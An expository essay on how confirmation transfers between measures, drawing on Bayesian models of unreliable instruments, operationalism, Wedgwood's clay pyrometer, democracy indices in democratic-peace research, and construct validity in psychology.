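With a sound game, the prediction had probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 before the laboratory results, and has 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 after them. With an unsound game it stays at 0.3. Allowing for both possibilities:

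before: 0.55v + 0.3(1 − v)

after: 0.83v + 0.3(1 − v)

rise: 0.28v

If the game is certainly sound, the old evidence raises the probability of the prediction by 0.28. If there is a 50% chance that the game is sound, the increase is 0.14. If the game is certainly unsound, there is no increase.

In this example, Cartwright's statement that confirmation does not transfer is strictly true only when v is zero. She could reply that if nobody has compared the game with the laboratory test, nobody has grounds for a particular v, and people can say only that the rise is between 0 and 0.28. That is a fair reply when people know nothing about the new measure, but they usually know something. For example, they have reason to give a higher v to a game that copies the laboratory task onto a smaller screen than to a quiz about road signs.

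The example also supports her view of where the work is needed. With v at 0.5, the prediction is at 0.565. It would rise only to 0.60 if further laboratory studies made the principle certain, but to 0.83 if a comparison showed that the game was sound.

Suppose the prediction fails, and tired drivers do not score lower. The probability that the principle is true then falls from 0.9 to about 0.83, and the probability that the game is sound falls from 0.5 to about 0.20. The failure counts mostly against the game because people were less sure of it to begin with. If both probabilities had started at 0.9, they would have fallen to about 0.65 for the principle and about 0.69 for the game.

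These figures rest on several independence assumptions, including that the laboratory results are no evidence about whether the game is sound. But those results might show that simple tapping tasks detect lapses of attention well, and the game might be a tapping task. If this raised v from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of the prediction would rise by about 0.25 instead of 0.14. The results might instead show that tired people mostly have long lapses, which the game does not record. If this lowered v to 0.2, the prediction would become slightly less probable than before, even though the principle had become much more probable.

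The calculation also assumes that once we know whether the principle is true and whether the game is sound, the old results don't help predict the new one. This would be wrong if both tests shared a flaw. For example, tired volunteers might guess what the researchers expect and make less effort. The old success would then make a new success more likely, but for a reason unrelated to attention.

Finally, the example assumes that an unsound game gives the predicted result with probability 0.3 whether or not the principle is true. But a game that measures something other than attention might still measure something related to it. Suppose that with an unsound game the predicted result has probability 0.5 if the principle is true and 0.2 if it is false. The old evidence then raises the prediction's probability by 0.28v + 0.12(1 − v), so some support transfers even if the game certainly measures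 a different attribute. A transfer can therefore be defended without showing that the new measure identifies the same items as the old one. However, the two probabilities might be reversed if the game rewards careless tapping and inattentive people tap carelessly. The old evidence would then lower the prediction's probability whenever v was below 0.3.

### When the original instrument is doubtful

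The laboratory test may be unsound too. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that is either fully reliable or no better than a random device. Let h be the prior probability of the hypothesis, r the probability that the instrument is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable instrument reports a positive. In the simplest case, a reliable instrument reports a positive exactly when the hypothesis is true. A positive then has probability r + a(1 − r) if the hypothesis is true and a(1 − r) if it is false. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the hypothesis after a positive is

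h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

With h and a both at 0.5, a positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.95 if r is 0.9, but only to 0.55 if r is 0.1. If r stays at 0.1 and h at 0.5, but a falls to 0.1, so that an unreliable instrument reports positives only a tenth of the time, the probability rises to 0.68 because a positive is less likely to be an accident.

The effects of doubting the old measure and doubting the new one multiply. When h and a are both 0.5, the formula simplifies to 0.5 + 0.5r, a rise of 0.5r. In the sleep example, the prediction is 0.7v more probable if the principle is true than if it is false, so its probability rises by 0.5r × 0.7v, or 0.35rv. If each measure has a 50% chance of being sound, the prediction gets a quarter of the support it would get from two sound measures.

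This assumes that whether one measure is sound is independent of whether the other is. Suppose instead that both rest on the same theory of attention, so that either both are sound, with probability s, or neither is. The rise is then 0.35s, and at s = 0.5 the prediction gets half the full support instead of a quarter. The support is greater because the new measure is sound whenever the old result is informative.

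The reliability of an instrument may also depend on the hypothesis, for instance if researchers justify the instrument by a theory that includes the hypothesis. Suppose the instrument is reliable with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. With h and a at 0.5, a positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.69. An instrument with the same average reliability, independent of the hypothesis, would raise it to 0.75. The dependent instrument gives less support because it is usually unreliable when the hypothesis is false, and so gives more false positives. If the hypothesis is improbable, the dependent instrument can give more support. With h at 0.1, it raises the probability to 0.20, and the independent one raises it to 0.16. Bovens and Hartmann point out that Bayesian treatments of the Duhem–Quine problem usually assume independence, although Duhem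 and Quine worried that hypotheses and background theories are interconnected.

### Repeating a test or using a different one

Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that, other things being equal, more varied evidence gives more support. The thesis fits most scientists' preference for getting a second positive from a new instrument rather than the old one. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable instrument gives each answer at random. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability (h) of 0.5, each instrument has a 0.1 probability of being reliable (r), and an unreliable instrument reports a positive with probability 0.2 (a). One positive raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.61. A second positive raises it to 0.71 if it comes from an independent instrument, but to 0.79 if it comes from the same one. The same instrument gives more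 support here because an unreliable instrument would report two positives in a row only one time in 25, so two positives raise the probability that it is reliable from 0.1 to 0.58.

A second positive result can also reduce support for a hypothesis. Suppose a geologist tests for two rare minerals, each of which is present with probability 0.3 if there is an ore deposit nearby and 0.1 if there is not. The testing kit has a 0.5 probability of being reliable, and an unreliable kit reports a positive nine times in ten. If the probability of a deposit starts at 0.5, a positive for the first mineral raises it to about 0.55, but a positive for the second lowers it to about 0.52. This is because a kit that reports both rare minerals is probably unreliable. After both positives, the probability that the kit is reliable has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.06.

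Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that in a version of the model with one hypothesis and two reports, independent instruments give more support exactly when (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 0.5. But he argued that unreliable instruments in science rarely behave like random devices. An economist who computes a misleading correlation and reruns the same command on the same data gets the same misleading correlation. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. A rerun with an identical set-up would have persuaded few physicists, since any fault would have affected it too. Another team, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam with a different detector, so its results were partly independent. The accepted explanation is a defect in OPERA's equipment.

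Claveau therefore let an unreliable instrument have a constant bias, so that it always reports a positive or always a negative. Here a is the probability that the bias is towards positives. A second positive from the same instrument then adds nothing at all, because a biased instrument was certain to repeat itself. With h at 0.5, the hypothesis ends up as follows:

| Evidence | r = 0.1, a = 0.2 | r = 0.9, a = 0.5 |
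|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Two from one instrument, random if unreliable | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Two from one instrument, biased if unreliable | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Two from independent instruments | 0.71 | 0.997 |

Constant bias is the better model of a measure that tracks the wrong attribute. If the phone game measures motivation instead of the intended attribute, it will do so each time it is used. A thousand more successes with it would show that the result is stable, but not which attribute the game measures.

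Claveau then let sources share some faults but not others, and found new exceptions to the thesis, all with r below about 0.18. Landes replied in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and that these exceptions disappear with a better one. Claveau and Grenier found in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2019) that the thesis can fail no matter how reliable the sources are, and called it at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

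In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), Osimani and Landes criticized the assumption, made by Claveau and by Bovens and Hartmann, that an unreliable instrument carries no information. Real instruments are often biased but still somewhat informative. In Osimani and Landes's model, the variety-of-evidence thesis still has exceptions, but fewer, and it holds in most cases where biased instruments are very biased. The most important factor is the ratio of false positives to true positives for each kind of instrument.

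The difference between random faults and constant bias also affects how people should calibrate an instrument, or test it on cases where they already know the answer. Bovens and Hartmann's example is testing an archaeological dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. Suppose r is 0.1 and a is 0.5, and the instrument correctly reports two known positives. If unreliable instruments give random reports, r rises to 0.31. If they are biased, r rises only to 0.18, because half of the biased instruments always report a positive. One known positive and one known negative make a better test, since no instrument with a constant bias can get both right.

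## When two measures measure the same thing

The company with the phone game could test whether it measures the same thing as the laboratory test by giving both to the same drivers. If both rank the drivers in much the same order, the game probably tracks what the laboratory test tracks, at least for drivers like these. Cartwright asks for this kind of evidence in the footnote requiring that a new measure identify the same items as the old one. But people can compare two measures only on items that both can handle, and they often want a new measure because the old one doesn't work on the items they now care about.

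### One name or two concepts

The American physicist Percy Bridgman had this problem when he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. All the known pressure gauges broke down, so he had to devise a succession of new ones for higher and higher pressures, with no established gauge to check the latest one against.

In 1927 Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it, a view now called operationalism. Surveyors measure a field with a tape, while astronomers measure the distance to the Moon by timing light's round trip. For Bridgman these were two concepts of length, and "strictly there should be a separate name" for each.

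Bridgman was so strict because of Einstein's theory of relativity. Before 1905 physicists had talked about distant events happening at the same moment without asking how anyone would check, and had assumed that an object's length does not depend on its speed. Relativity showed that both were mistakes, and Bridgman thought physicists could have avoided them by paying attention to the operations they used to measure things. His example was measuring a moving streetcar with a metre stick. The person measuring has to jump aboard with the stick, and only an experiment could show whether the result depends on jumping from the front or from behind, or on what the stick is made of.

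Bridgman allowed scientists to keep one name for two operations if the results agreed, within experimental error, wherever both applied. But he called this a "practical justification for retaining the same name", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Suppose two gauges agree at every pressure up to the point where the first one bursts. The second gauge's readings above that point might still be wrong, or might reflect something other than pressure. On Bridgman's strict view, nobody could fully provide the defence Cartwright asks for in the footnote, because every new measure brings a new concept.

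Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts in a way that was "not only practically unmanageable, but theoretically endless". The gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature. If physicists have three ways to measure each, the rule turns one law into 27, each of which needs its own support. Hempel thought science aims at a simple, unified account of what happens, and that concepts are useful because laws link them to each other. As people discover more laws, they often have good reason to change how they measure a concept, which they could not do if the measurement were the concept's whole meaning.

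The philosopher Donald Gillies raised a different problem. If a method of measurement defines its concept, the method is automatically valid, and it is pointless to ask whether it measures the right thing. A company could define attention as the score on its game, and nobody could say that the game failed to measure attention.

Hasok Chang, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, accepts much of this criticism. He argues that measuring is only one way people use a concept, so an operation can fix only one part of its meaning. People also use "length" when they work out whether a sofa will fit through a door. A measure is valid if it fits with the other parts of the meaning. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations went too far.

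Chang defends Bridgman on one point, that the burden of proof is on those who claim that different methods measure the same concept. Critics often say that operationalism must be wrong because people can measure one concept in several ways, but this assumes what they need to show. Cartwright's footnote puts the burden in the same place, without adopting Bridgman's view of meaning.

### Wedgwood's clay

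Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, needed to know how hot his kilns were. He couldn't use mercury thermometers because mercury boils at about 675 °F, far below the heat of a kiln. In the early 1780s he made a thermometer out of clay, which shrinks when fired. As Ellen Embleton of the Royal Society explains, he moulded pieces to fit the widest part of a tapering gap in a brass gauge. After firing, a piece was smaller, so it slid further along the gap, and he read its position in "degrees Wedgwood".

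Wedgwood reported that his pyrometer served him well in his factories. A potter can repeat last week's firing by matching last week's reading, without knowing the temperature in Fahrenheit. But a scientist who wanted to apply what people had learned with mercury thermometers needed to know how the two scales were related.

Wedgwood built one out of silver. He measured how much a piece of silver expanded, at lower heats that a mercury thermometer could also measure and at higher heats where his clay had begun to shrink. From this he concluded that his scale began at about 1,077 °F and that each of his degrees was worth 130 °F:

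°F = 1,077 + 130 × °W

On his scale silver melted at 28 degrees, which gives 1,077 + 130 × 28 = 4,717 °F. The modern value is about 1,763 °F. Chang's 2004 book on the history of the thermometer has a table of such figures, which NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces. These are some of them, all in °F except for the clay readings:

| Melting point | Clay reading (°W) | Wedgwood's conversion | Later conversion | Rival methods | Modern value |
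|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 28 or 22 | 4,717 | 1,893 | 1,000 to 2,233 | about 1,763 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 2,518 | 1,301 to 2,590 | about 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 8,696 | 1,601 to 3,479 | 2,100 to 2,190 |

The silver bridge worked only if silver expanded in step with mercury at low heats and with the shrinking clay at high ones, and Wedgwood had no independent evidence for either. Chang compares it to "a bridge made of three twisted planks". Critics argued that Wedgwood had set both the starting point and the value of a degree too high. The later conversion in the table lowered the starting point to 517 °F and the value of a degree to roughly 62.5 °F. With the lower clay reading for silver, this conversion gives a figure for silver near the modern one, but its figure for cast iron is still about four times too high.

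Wedgwood's clay did not shrink in proportion to temperature, so no fixed value for a degree would have worked. On modern figures, the glow that marked the start of his scale appears at about 1,036 °F. One of his degrees equaled about 26 °F between that point and the melting point of silver, but about 4 °F between the melting points of silver and cast iron. Other people also had trouble reproducing his clay pieces.

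That argument uses modern values, which nobody had at the time. Wedgwood's critics had only rival methods, each with an untested assumption. Some people measured the expansion of platinum and assumed that it expands evenly. Others dropped a hot object into ice or water and calculated its temperature from how much ice melted or how much the water warmed. They assumed that the object gives up the same amount of heat for each degree it cools. Timing how long an object took to cool required a law of cooling that held at high temperatures. Air thermometers required air to expand evenly, and even the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault's careful comparisons in the 1840s reached only about 340 °C. Chang concludes that each rival was as poorly established as Wedgwood's clay, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

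The table shows only rough agreement, with rival figures for cast iron differing by nearly 1,900 °F. But Wedgwood's lowest figure for the metal, 17,977 °F, is more than 14,000 °F above the highest of them. The agreement was also better evidence than Chang's summary suggests, because the methods were unlikely to share one large error. Uneven expansion in platinum, for example, would not make ice melt at the wrong rate. By the reasoning of Claveau's model of biased instruments, several rough methods with unrelated faults can support a result better than endless repetition of one.

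Chang proposes two criteria for extending a measure to a new domain. The first is conformity: the new measure should fit whatever meaning the concept already has there. People already assumed that a fire hot enough to melt iron was hotter than one that could only melt tin, so a scale that reversed this order would have failed. The second is overlap: the old and new measures should give consistent results where both apply. The silver bridge nominally met both criteria. These criteria are reasonable minimum requirements, but meeting them over a narrow range is weak evidence about what happens thousands of degrees away.

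Extending temperature measurement went better at the cold end of the scale. In Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded temperatures down to −120 °F with a mercury thermometer. The mercury had frozen and contracted, so the readings no longer tracked the air temperature. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet checked an air thermometer against a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a junction of two metals. With the thermocouple, he measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. Gmelin's case is more worrying for transfer because he had not changed his instrument.

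### Error or a different quantity

Suppose two thermometers agree in melting ice and in boiling water, but in warm water one reads 50 °C and the other 52 °C. One explanation is that they measure the same quantity and at least one is inaccurate. The other explanation is that both are accurate but measure different quantities.

The philosopher Eran Tal argues that evidence alone can never decide between these explanations. A systematic error recurs in the same way every time, so repeating the measurement does not expose it. When two instruments disagree, we can always suppose that they measure one quantity and that a systematic error accounts for the gap, or we can take every reading at face value and conclude that they measure two. Further readings will fit both explanations. Agreement between instruments leaves a similar choice, since two different quantities might happen to have the same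 value, or two errors might cancel out.

Bridgman's rule avoids the problem only by giving every procedure its own quantity, so no two procedures can ever disagree. In his thesis, *The Epistemology of Measurement*, Tal proposes instead that people measure something by modelling a physical process in simplified form and estimating one of the model's parameters. The model covers the instrument as well as the object, so it implies how the reading should differ from the true value and how uncertain that correction is. On this account, two procedures measure the same quantity if their models treat the results as estimates of the same parameter and the corrected results agree within the uncertainties the models imply.

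Metrologists, who study measurement and maintain its standards, have a simple test for the second condition. Let x and y be the corrected results, and u and w their standard uncertainties. If the errors are independent, the results are usually compatible when

|x − y| ≤ 2 × √(u² + w²)

Suppose the thermometers read 50.0 and 50.8 after correction, with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.4. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the gap of 0.8 is acceptable. If the second thermometer's uncertainty were only 0.1, the limit would be about 0.63 and the results would conflict. The metrologists would then look for an effect that one of the models leaves out. If they kept failing to find one, they might decide that the thermometers were measuring two different quantities.

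Atomic clocks are Tal's main example. Physicists define the second by radiation from a caesium atom at absolute zero, a temperature that no real clock can reach, so they correct each clock's output using a model of how heat affects the atoms. They also correct for height, because general relativity implies that a clock in Boulder, Colorado, about 1,650 metres above sea level, gains nearly six millionths of a second a year on one at sea level. Physicists say that both clocks measure the same thing, because a theory with much other support predicts the size of the gap. An operationalist could say instead that one measures "mountain time" and the other "sea-level time".

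Tal's account risks letting people reconcile any two measures by inventing corrections or claiming large uncertainties. The correction for height is credible because it comes from a theory that nobody made up to get the clocks to agree. Wedgwood had no comparable theory of clay, and a political scientist who finds that two lists of democracies differ over three states has little comparable theory to use. Examining the three states will show how the definitions treat them differently, but it may not show whether one list contains a mistake or the lists represent two ideas of democracy.

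### Whether agreement is circular

If we trust the platinum thermometer because it agrees with the calorimeter, and trust the calorimeter because it agrees with the platinum thermometer, the justification seems circular. Tal (2013) describes a more general version of this problem in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*. People need a reliable way to measure mass to test a theory of mass, but they need to know how mass relates to things like force and motion to check that the method is reliable.

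Chang answers that people improve the concept and the measure together, over many rounds. They began with a rough sense of hot and cold, and noticed that fluids expand when placed in things that feel hotter. They used that to build instruments, and in some cases came to trust the instruments over their own skin. For instance, caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermometer shows the opposite. Each round relied on earlier beliefs and corrected some of them, which is circular only if the starting point must assume nothing.

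Chang also thinks that progress of this kind cannot mean getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a thermometer with temperature itself. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts the history but resists that conclusion. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, which is chemists' standard amount of a substance. In the early twentieth century Jean Perrin worked it out from the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, known as Brownian motion. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron by watching oil drops. Dividing the charge of a mole of electrons by that of one electron gives the constant, which on modern figures is

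96,485 coulombs ÷ (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) ≈ 6.02 × 10²³

Perrin used Brownian motion as evidence, while Millikan treated it only as noise. Other physicists got similar values from the glow of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. Isaac argues that this agreement shows a stable feature of the world, because the methods relied on different theories and none assumed the value. He adds that all of the methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement on the number is not the same kind of evidence for that assumption.

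Isaac is right that the agreement is hard to explain as a product of human conventions. But to move support from an old measure to a new one, we need good reason to expect that the two will go on agreeing, and we can have that without settling whether measures correspond to reality. Agreement between methods that could easily have disagreed provides such a reason. It is much weaker evidence when people copied one measure from the other or adjusted one until it matched.

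Isaac limits his argument to measures for which differences between values are meaningful, as they are for degrees of temperature. He excludes procedures that only sort things into categories or rank them. Many measures in social science do only that. Tal also doubts that repeated refinement can settle what a well-being questionnaire ought to measure, since that also depends on ethical considerations.

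### Indices of democracy

Political scientists have many indices of democracy. Most research on democracy and war has used Polity, which scores countries on a 21-point scale. The score depends heavily on how a country chooses its chief executive and what limits that person's power. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, combines ratings from more than 2,600 country experts. Other indices sort countries into democracies and non-democracies. *Relationships between democracy measures*, an online guide, gives a median correlation of 0.82 between pairs of these yes-or-no measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

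In *Correlation Versus Interchangeability*, Casper and Tufis (2003) tested whether measures that correlate this well are interchangeable. They took a statistical model of what makes countries democratic from the existing literature and ran it on more than 120 countries from 1951 to 1992. They then changed the index of democracy, the period and the countries' level of development. Some findings held up, but most did not.

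Their results for 1975 to 1992 appear in *Example Analysis*, a tutorial for users of another index. The model had nine predictors and was run on three indices, Polity, Freedom House and one by the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. Five predictors, including national income and having a parliamentary system, were statistically significant on all three indices, and two were significant on none. Of the other two, openness to trade was significant only on Polity, and having a presidential system only on Freedom House.

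So for this period, the choice of index changed whether two of the nine predictors were significant, which is less alarming than the overall conclusion. A significant result and a nonsignificant one can also be compatible. With Polity, the estimated effect of a presidential system was positive too, but too uncertain to rule out zero. But agreement between the indices did not guarantee a sound result. The tutorial reran the model with the Unified Democracy Scores, which combine ten sets of ratings and estimate how uncertain each score is. Economic growth had been significant on all three indices, but was no longer significant once the model allowed for this uncertainty.

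A little algebra shows why a high correlation guarantees so little. Suppose indices A and B have a correlation of r, and A has a correlation of s with some third thing, such as growth. Then B's correlation with growth can lie anywhere in the range

r × s ± √((1 − r²) × (1 − s²))

If r is 0.9 and s is 0.4, the range is about −0.04 to 0.76. So a researcher who found a moderate relationship using A might find a strong one using B, or none.

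Democracy indices agree less when researchers use them to study change. Bernhard, Örsün and Bayer (2016), in *Democratization in Conflict Studies*, found correlations of 0.866 to 0.944 between several indices. When they used the indices to identify countries that had moved all the way to democracy or to autocracy, most correlations fell to between 0.3 and 0.5. For partial moves, the average correlation was below 0.25. This makes sense if most countries' regimes stay the same for decades. Two indices can both rate Sweden as democratic and North Korea as undemocratic, which keeps the overall correlation high, but give different dates for when a country in between began to change.

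The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the indices are not independent. Bernhard and colleagues point out that one index in the pair correlated at 0.944 uses parts of the other, Polity. Perrin and Millikan, by contrast, used different methods to reach similar numbers.

### Do democracies fight each other?

In August 1914 Germany went to war with France. German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but the emperor appointed the chancellor, whom parliament could not dismiss. If a democracy is any state where most men can vote for a parliament, two democracies fought each other in the First World War. If the government must also answer to the people's representatives, Germany was not a democracy, and the war is no exception to the principle that democracies don't fight each other. Either definition may be reasonable, but choosing the second *because*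 of 1914 protects the principle from evidence.

A better approach is to apply several definitions to the whole record. Bernhard and colleagues did this for pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, from 1952 to 1985. They studied the start of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, using up to 18,055 observations, each covering one pair in one year. They were mainly testing a different claim, by Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, that countries becoming democratic are more prone to conflict.

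That claim did not hold up across democracy indices. With Polity, which Mansfield and Snyder had used, a partial move towards democracy raised the odds of a dispute by more than half. With three other indices that could identify partial moves, the effect was not statistically significant, and with two of those the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

The claim that established democracies keep peace with each other held up much better. On the three indices that sorted states into types, the odds of a dispute between two democracies were about 33, 51 and 55 percent of the odds between two non-democracies, other things being equal. The remaining models used scales, and in all of them the risk fell as the less democratic state of the pair became more democratic. There was no evidence of such a peace in pairs with only one democracy, which had no fewer disputes than pairs with none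 and, on two of the three indices, had somewhat more.

Each of these results shows lower odds, a weaker claim than the slogan that democracies do not go to war with each other. Testing the slogan also requires choosing a measure of war. Bernhard and colleagues ran further tests on disputes with at least one battle death and on wars, which their data define as having at least a thousand such deaths.

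Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez (2018), in *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace*, also found that the core of the democratic peace holds under different measures of democracy, though the size of the gap between the two states' scores matters too. The published version rated countries on a continuous scale over more than 33,000 pair-years, and The World's *Checking democratic peace* (2021) describes it as a test of "every definition of democracy". A continuous scale avoids having to decide where democracy begins, but it does not cover every definition, because someone still has to decide what the scale measures.

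Researchers can vary that too by using V-Dem's ratings. *Reassessing the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2018) used them for 173 countries from 1900 to 2010, and its outcome was disputes that killed at least one person. V-Dem's general index correlates with Polity at about 0.84, but the two differ importantly for the early decades, partly because V-Dem takes better account of who could vote. In 1930, no country with Polity's top score exceeded 0.84 out of 1 on V-Dem's index.

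Their model gives each pair of states a risk that depends on the score of the stronger state (d), the score of the weaker one (e) and the product of the two:

log odds of a fatal dispute = a + b × d + c × e + g × (d × e) + other factors

If g is negative, democracy in one state lowers the risk more when the other state is more democratic, as the democratic peace implies. Hegre and colleagues ran the model separately for elections, the limits that courts and legislatures place on leaders, and pressure from civil society, such as unions and protest movements. All three seemed to restrain democracies from fighting each other, but when they tested the three against one another, elections had the weakest support. The published version, *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell 2020), found that civil society was the strongest and most consistent predictor of peace.

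The evidence for this ranking is weaker than the evidence for the peace. In 2010 the measures of the three restraints correlated with each other at 0.77 or more, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Elections may also help create strong civil societies, and the model would not count that as an effect of elections.

These studies applied the new indices to past disputes and found new support, rather than transferring the old support to the new indices. They therefore did not have to show that V-Dem and Polity identify the same states. The support is only partly new, because the studies cover many of the same disputes as earlier work. Researchers could apply the new indices to past disputes only because historical records let experts rate countries as they were a century ago.

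The findings about restraints also help predict whether the result would hold under definitions that nobody has tried yet. If Hegre and colleagues are right, a new index that ignored the press but tracked civil society and limits on leaders would probably preserve the result. An index that counted only elections would be riskier, because it would group countries that have active unions and independent courts with countries that have neither.

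## Construct validity and measures never validated

Anxiety is a construct, so researchers can't look up how anxious a student is. They have to infer it from evidence such as questionnaire answers, sweaty palms or friends' opinions, any of which can mislead. By contrast, political scientists who disagree about whether a country was a democracy in 1930 can look up who had the vote and what the courts could do. To validate a measure of a construct, researchers have to give evidence and arguments for interpreting its scores as amounts of that construct.

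### Wellbeing as a single number

Bradburn and colleagues required the three parts of a measure (the concept, its representation and the rules for assigning values) to fit one another. The defence of that fit is usually an informal argument, but occasionally, as *Why Trust Science?* notes, it is a theorem. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, numbers called utilities can represent them, and the person will always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two gambles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent.

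Cartwright's example of a bad fit is the measurement of wellbeing. On the capabilities approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed in different ways, a person's wellbeing depends on what they can do and be. For Sen, wellbeing is roughly the set of worthwhile lives open to a person. Nussbaum lists ten spheres of life and holds that everyone should be above a minimum in each. Both deny that people can generally rank these goods or trade them against one another. Nussbaum calls it a "tragic trade-off" when someone who is already below the minimum in one sphere loses more there to gain in another.

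Suppose Ana scores 0.9 for health and 0.3 for education, and Ben scores 0.5 and 0.6. An index that averages the two gives Ana 0.60 and Ben 0.55. If education counts double, Ana gets 0.50 and Ben about 0.57. Sen denies the completeness that von Neumann and Morgenstern needed. On his view, there may be no fact about whether Ana or Ben is better off, in which case neither ranking is correct. His approach can still rank someone with 0.6 for health and 0.7 for education above Ben, because that person is better off in both respects. But an index that gives everyone a single number ranks every pair whose numbers differ, including pairs that the concept leaves unranked.

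Several indices do this anyway. Cartwright cites a manuscript by Travis Chamberlain about two of them, a deprivation measure by Alkire and Foster and a revised Human Development Index by Krishnakumar. Chamberlain argues that although their procedures are sophisticated, nobody has a good argument that they measure wellbeing in the capabilities sense. A government that has one budget and must put somebody first has a reason to use a decision rule, and the index may be a sensible one, but that is no evidence that the number measures what Sen described.

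A measure whose parts fit together may still not suit its purpose. A count of households below the American poverty line treats a family of four on $25,000 the same as one on $5,000, while a "depth of poverty" measure gives more weight to the poorer family. The count is fine for estimating how many families qualify for a benefit, but the depth measure is probably better for estimating how much suffering there is.

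### Four kinds of evidence about one test

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an invented example. Students take a test, X. A researcher then tells them that they have failed a psychology exam and measures how much their palms sweat. Scores on X and sweating have a correlation of 0.50. If the researcher only wants to predict sweating, X needs no validation beyond that correlation and a description of the study. Sweating is then the criterion, and the correlation is *criterion evidence*. Psychologists call such evidence predictive if they measure the criterion later than the test, and concurrent if they measure it at about the same time.

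The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl added that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis have the highest average score of four groups, and people diagnosed as psychopathic have the lowest. These results are *convergent evidence*, because they show that X is related to things that should be related to anxiety. X also has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which would be strange if it measured ambition. This is *discriminant evidence*, because it shows that X is unrelated to things that should be unrelated to anxiety.

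X and the established questionnaire may agree partly because some students admit to weaknesses more readily than others on any questionnaire. Friends make mistakes too, but different ones, so X's correlation of 0.45 with their ratings may support the claim about anxiety more strongly than its correlation of 0.68 with the established questionnaire.

*Content evidence* concerns whether the questions are a fair sample of the subject. For a spelling test, someone can draw words at random from a dictionary. No such list exists for anxieties, but people can still notice gaps. If X asked only about exams, it would miss students who worry about money or illness. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called this fault construct underrepresentation. The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also reflect something else. If X used long, complicated sentences,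 the scores would partly reflect how well students read.

The criterion used to validate a test can itself be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over and straightened a desk blotter. A researcher who used such ratings to validate a test of rigidity would be comparing one small sample of behaviour with another. If the two disagreed, the test might be the better measure.

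### A network of expected relations

On Cronbach and Meehl's account, these scattered results are evidence about anxiety because a theory connects them. They held that scientists make clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called the system of such laws a *nomological network*. The laws connect constructs with each other or with things people can observe, such as sweating. To validate a test, a researcher adds the claim that it measures the construct, derives predictions from the enlarged network, and checks them. Duhem's problem arises again here, because a prediction may fail through a fault in the test, the theory or the experiment.

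This account is close to Cartwright's view that a claim gets its meaning from how people use it. Cronbach and Meehl, who also cite Wilfrid Sellars, drew the same consequence as she does. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Someone who rejects the theory behind a test has to validate the test again for their own concept.

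But the network can also be used to defend transfer without comparing two measures directly. Physicists speak of the temperature of the Sun and of a gas in a room, though no instrument works on both, because one well-supported theory connects the two measurement procedures to the same quantity. A good enough theory can therefore replace the overlap that Chang asked for between an old measure and a new one.

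A network can also justify trusting a measure over the criterion that first supported it. Psychologists accepted Alfred Binet's intelligence scale partly because children's scores agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would usually trust the score and ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement. Cronbach and Meehl compared this to the way thermometers replaced the sense of touch. But thermometers had stronger support than IQ, because physicists had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands.

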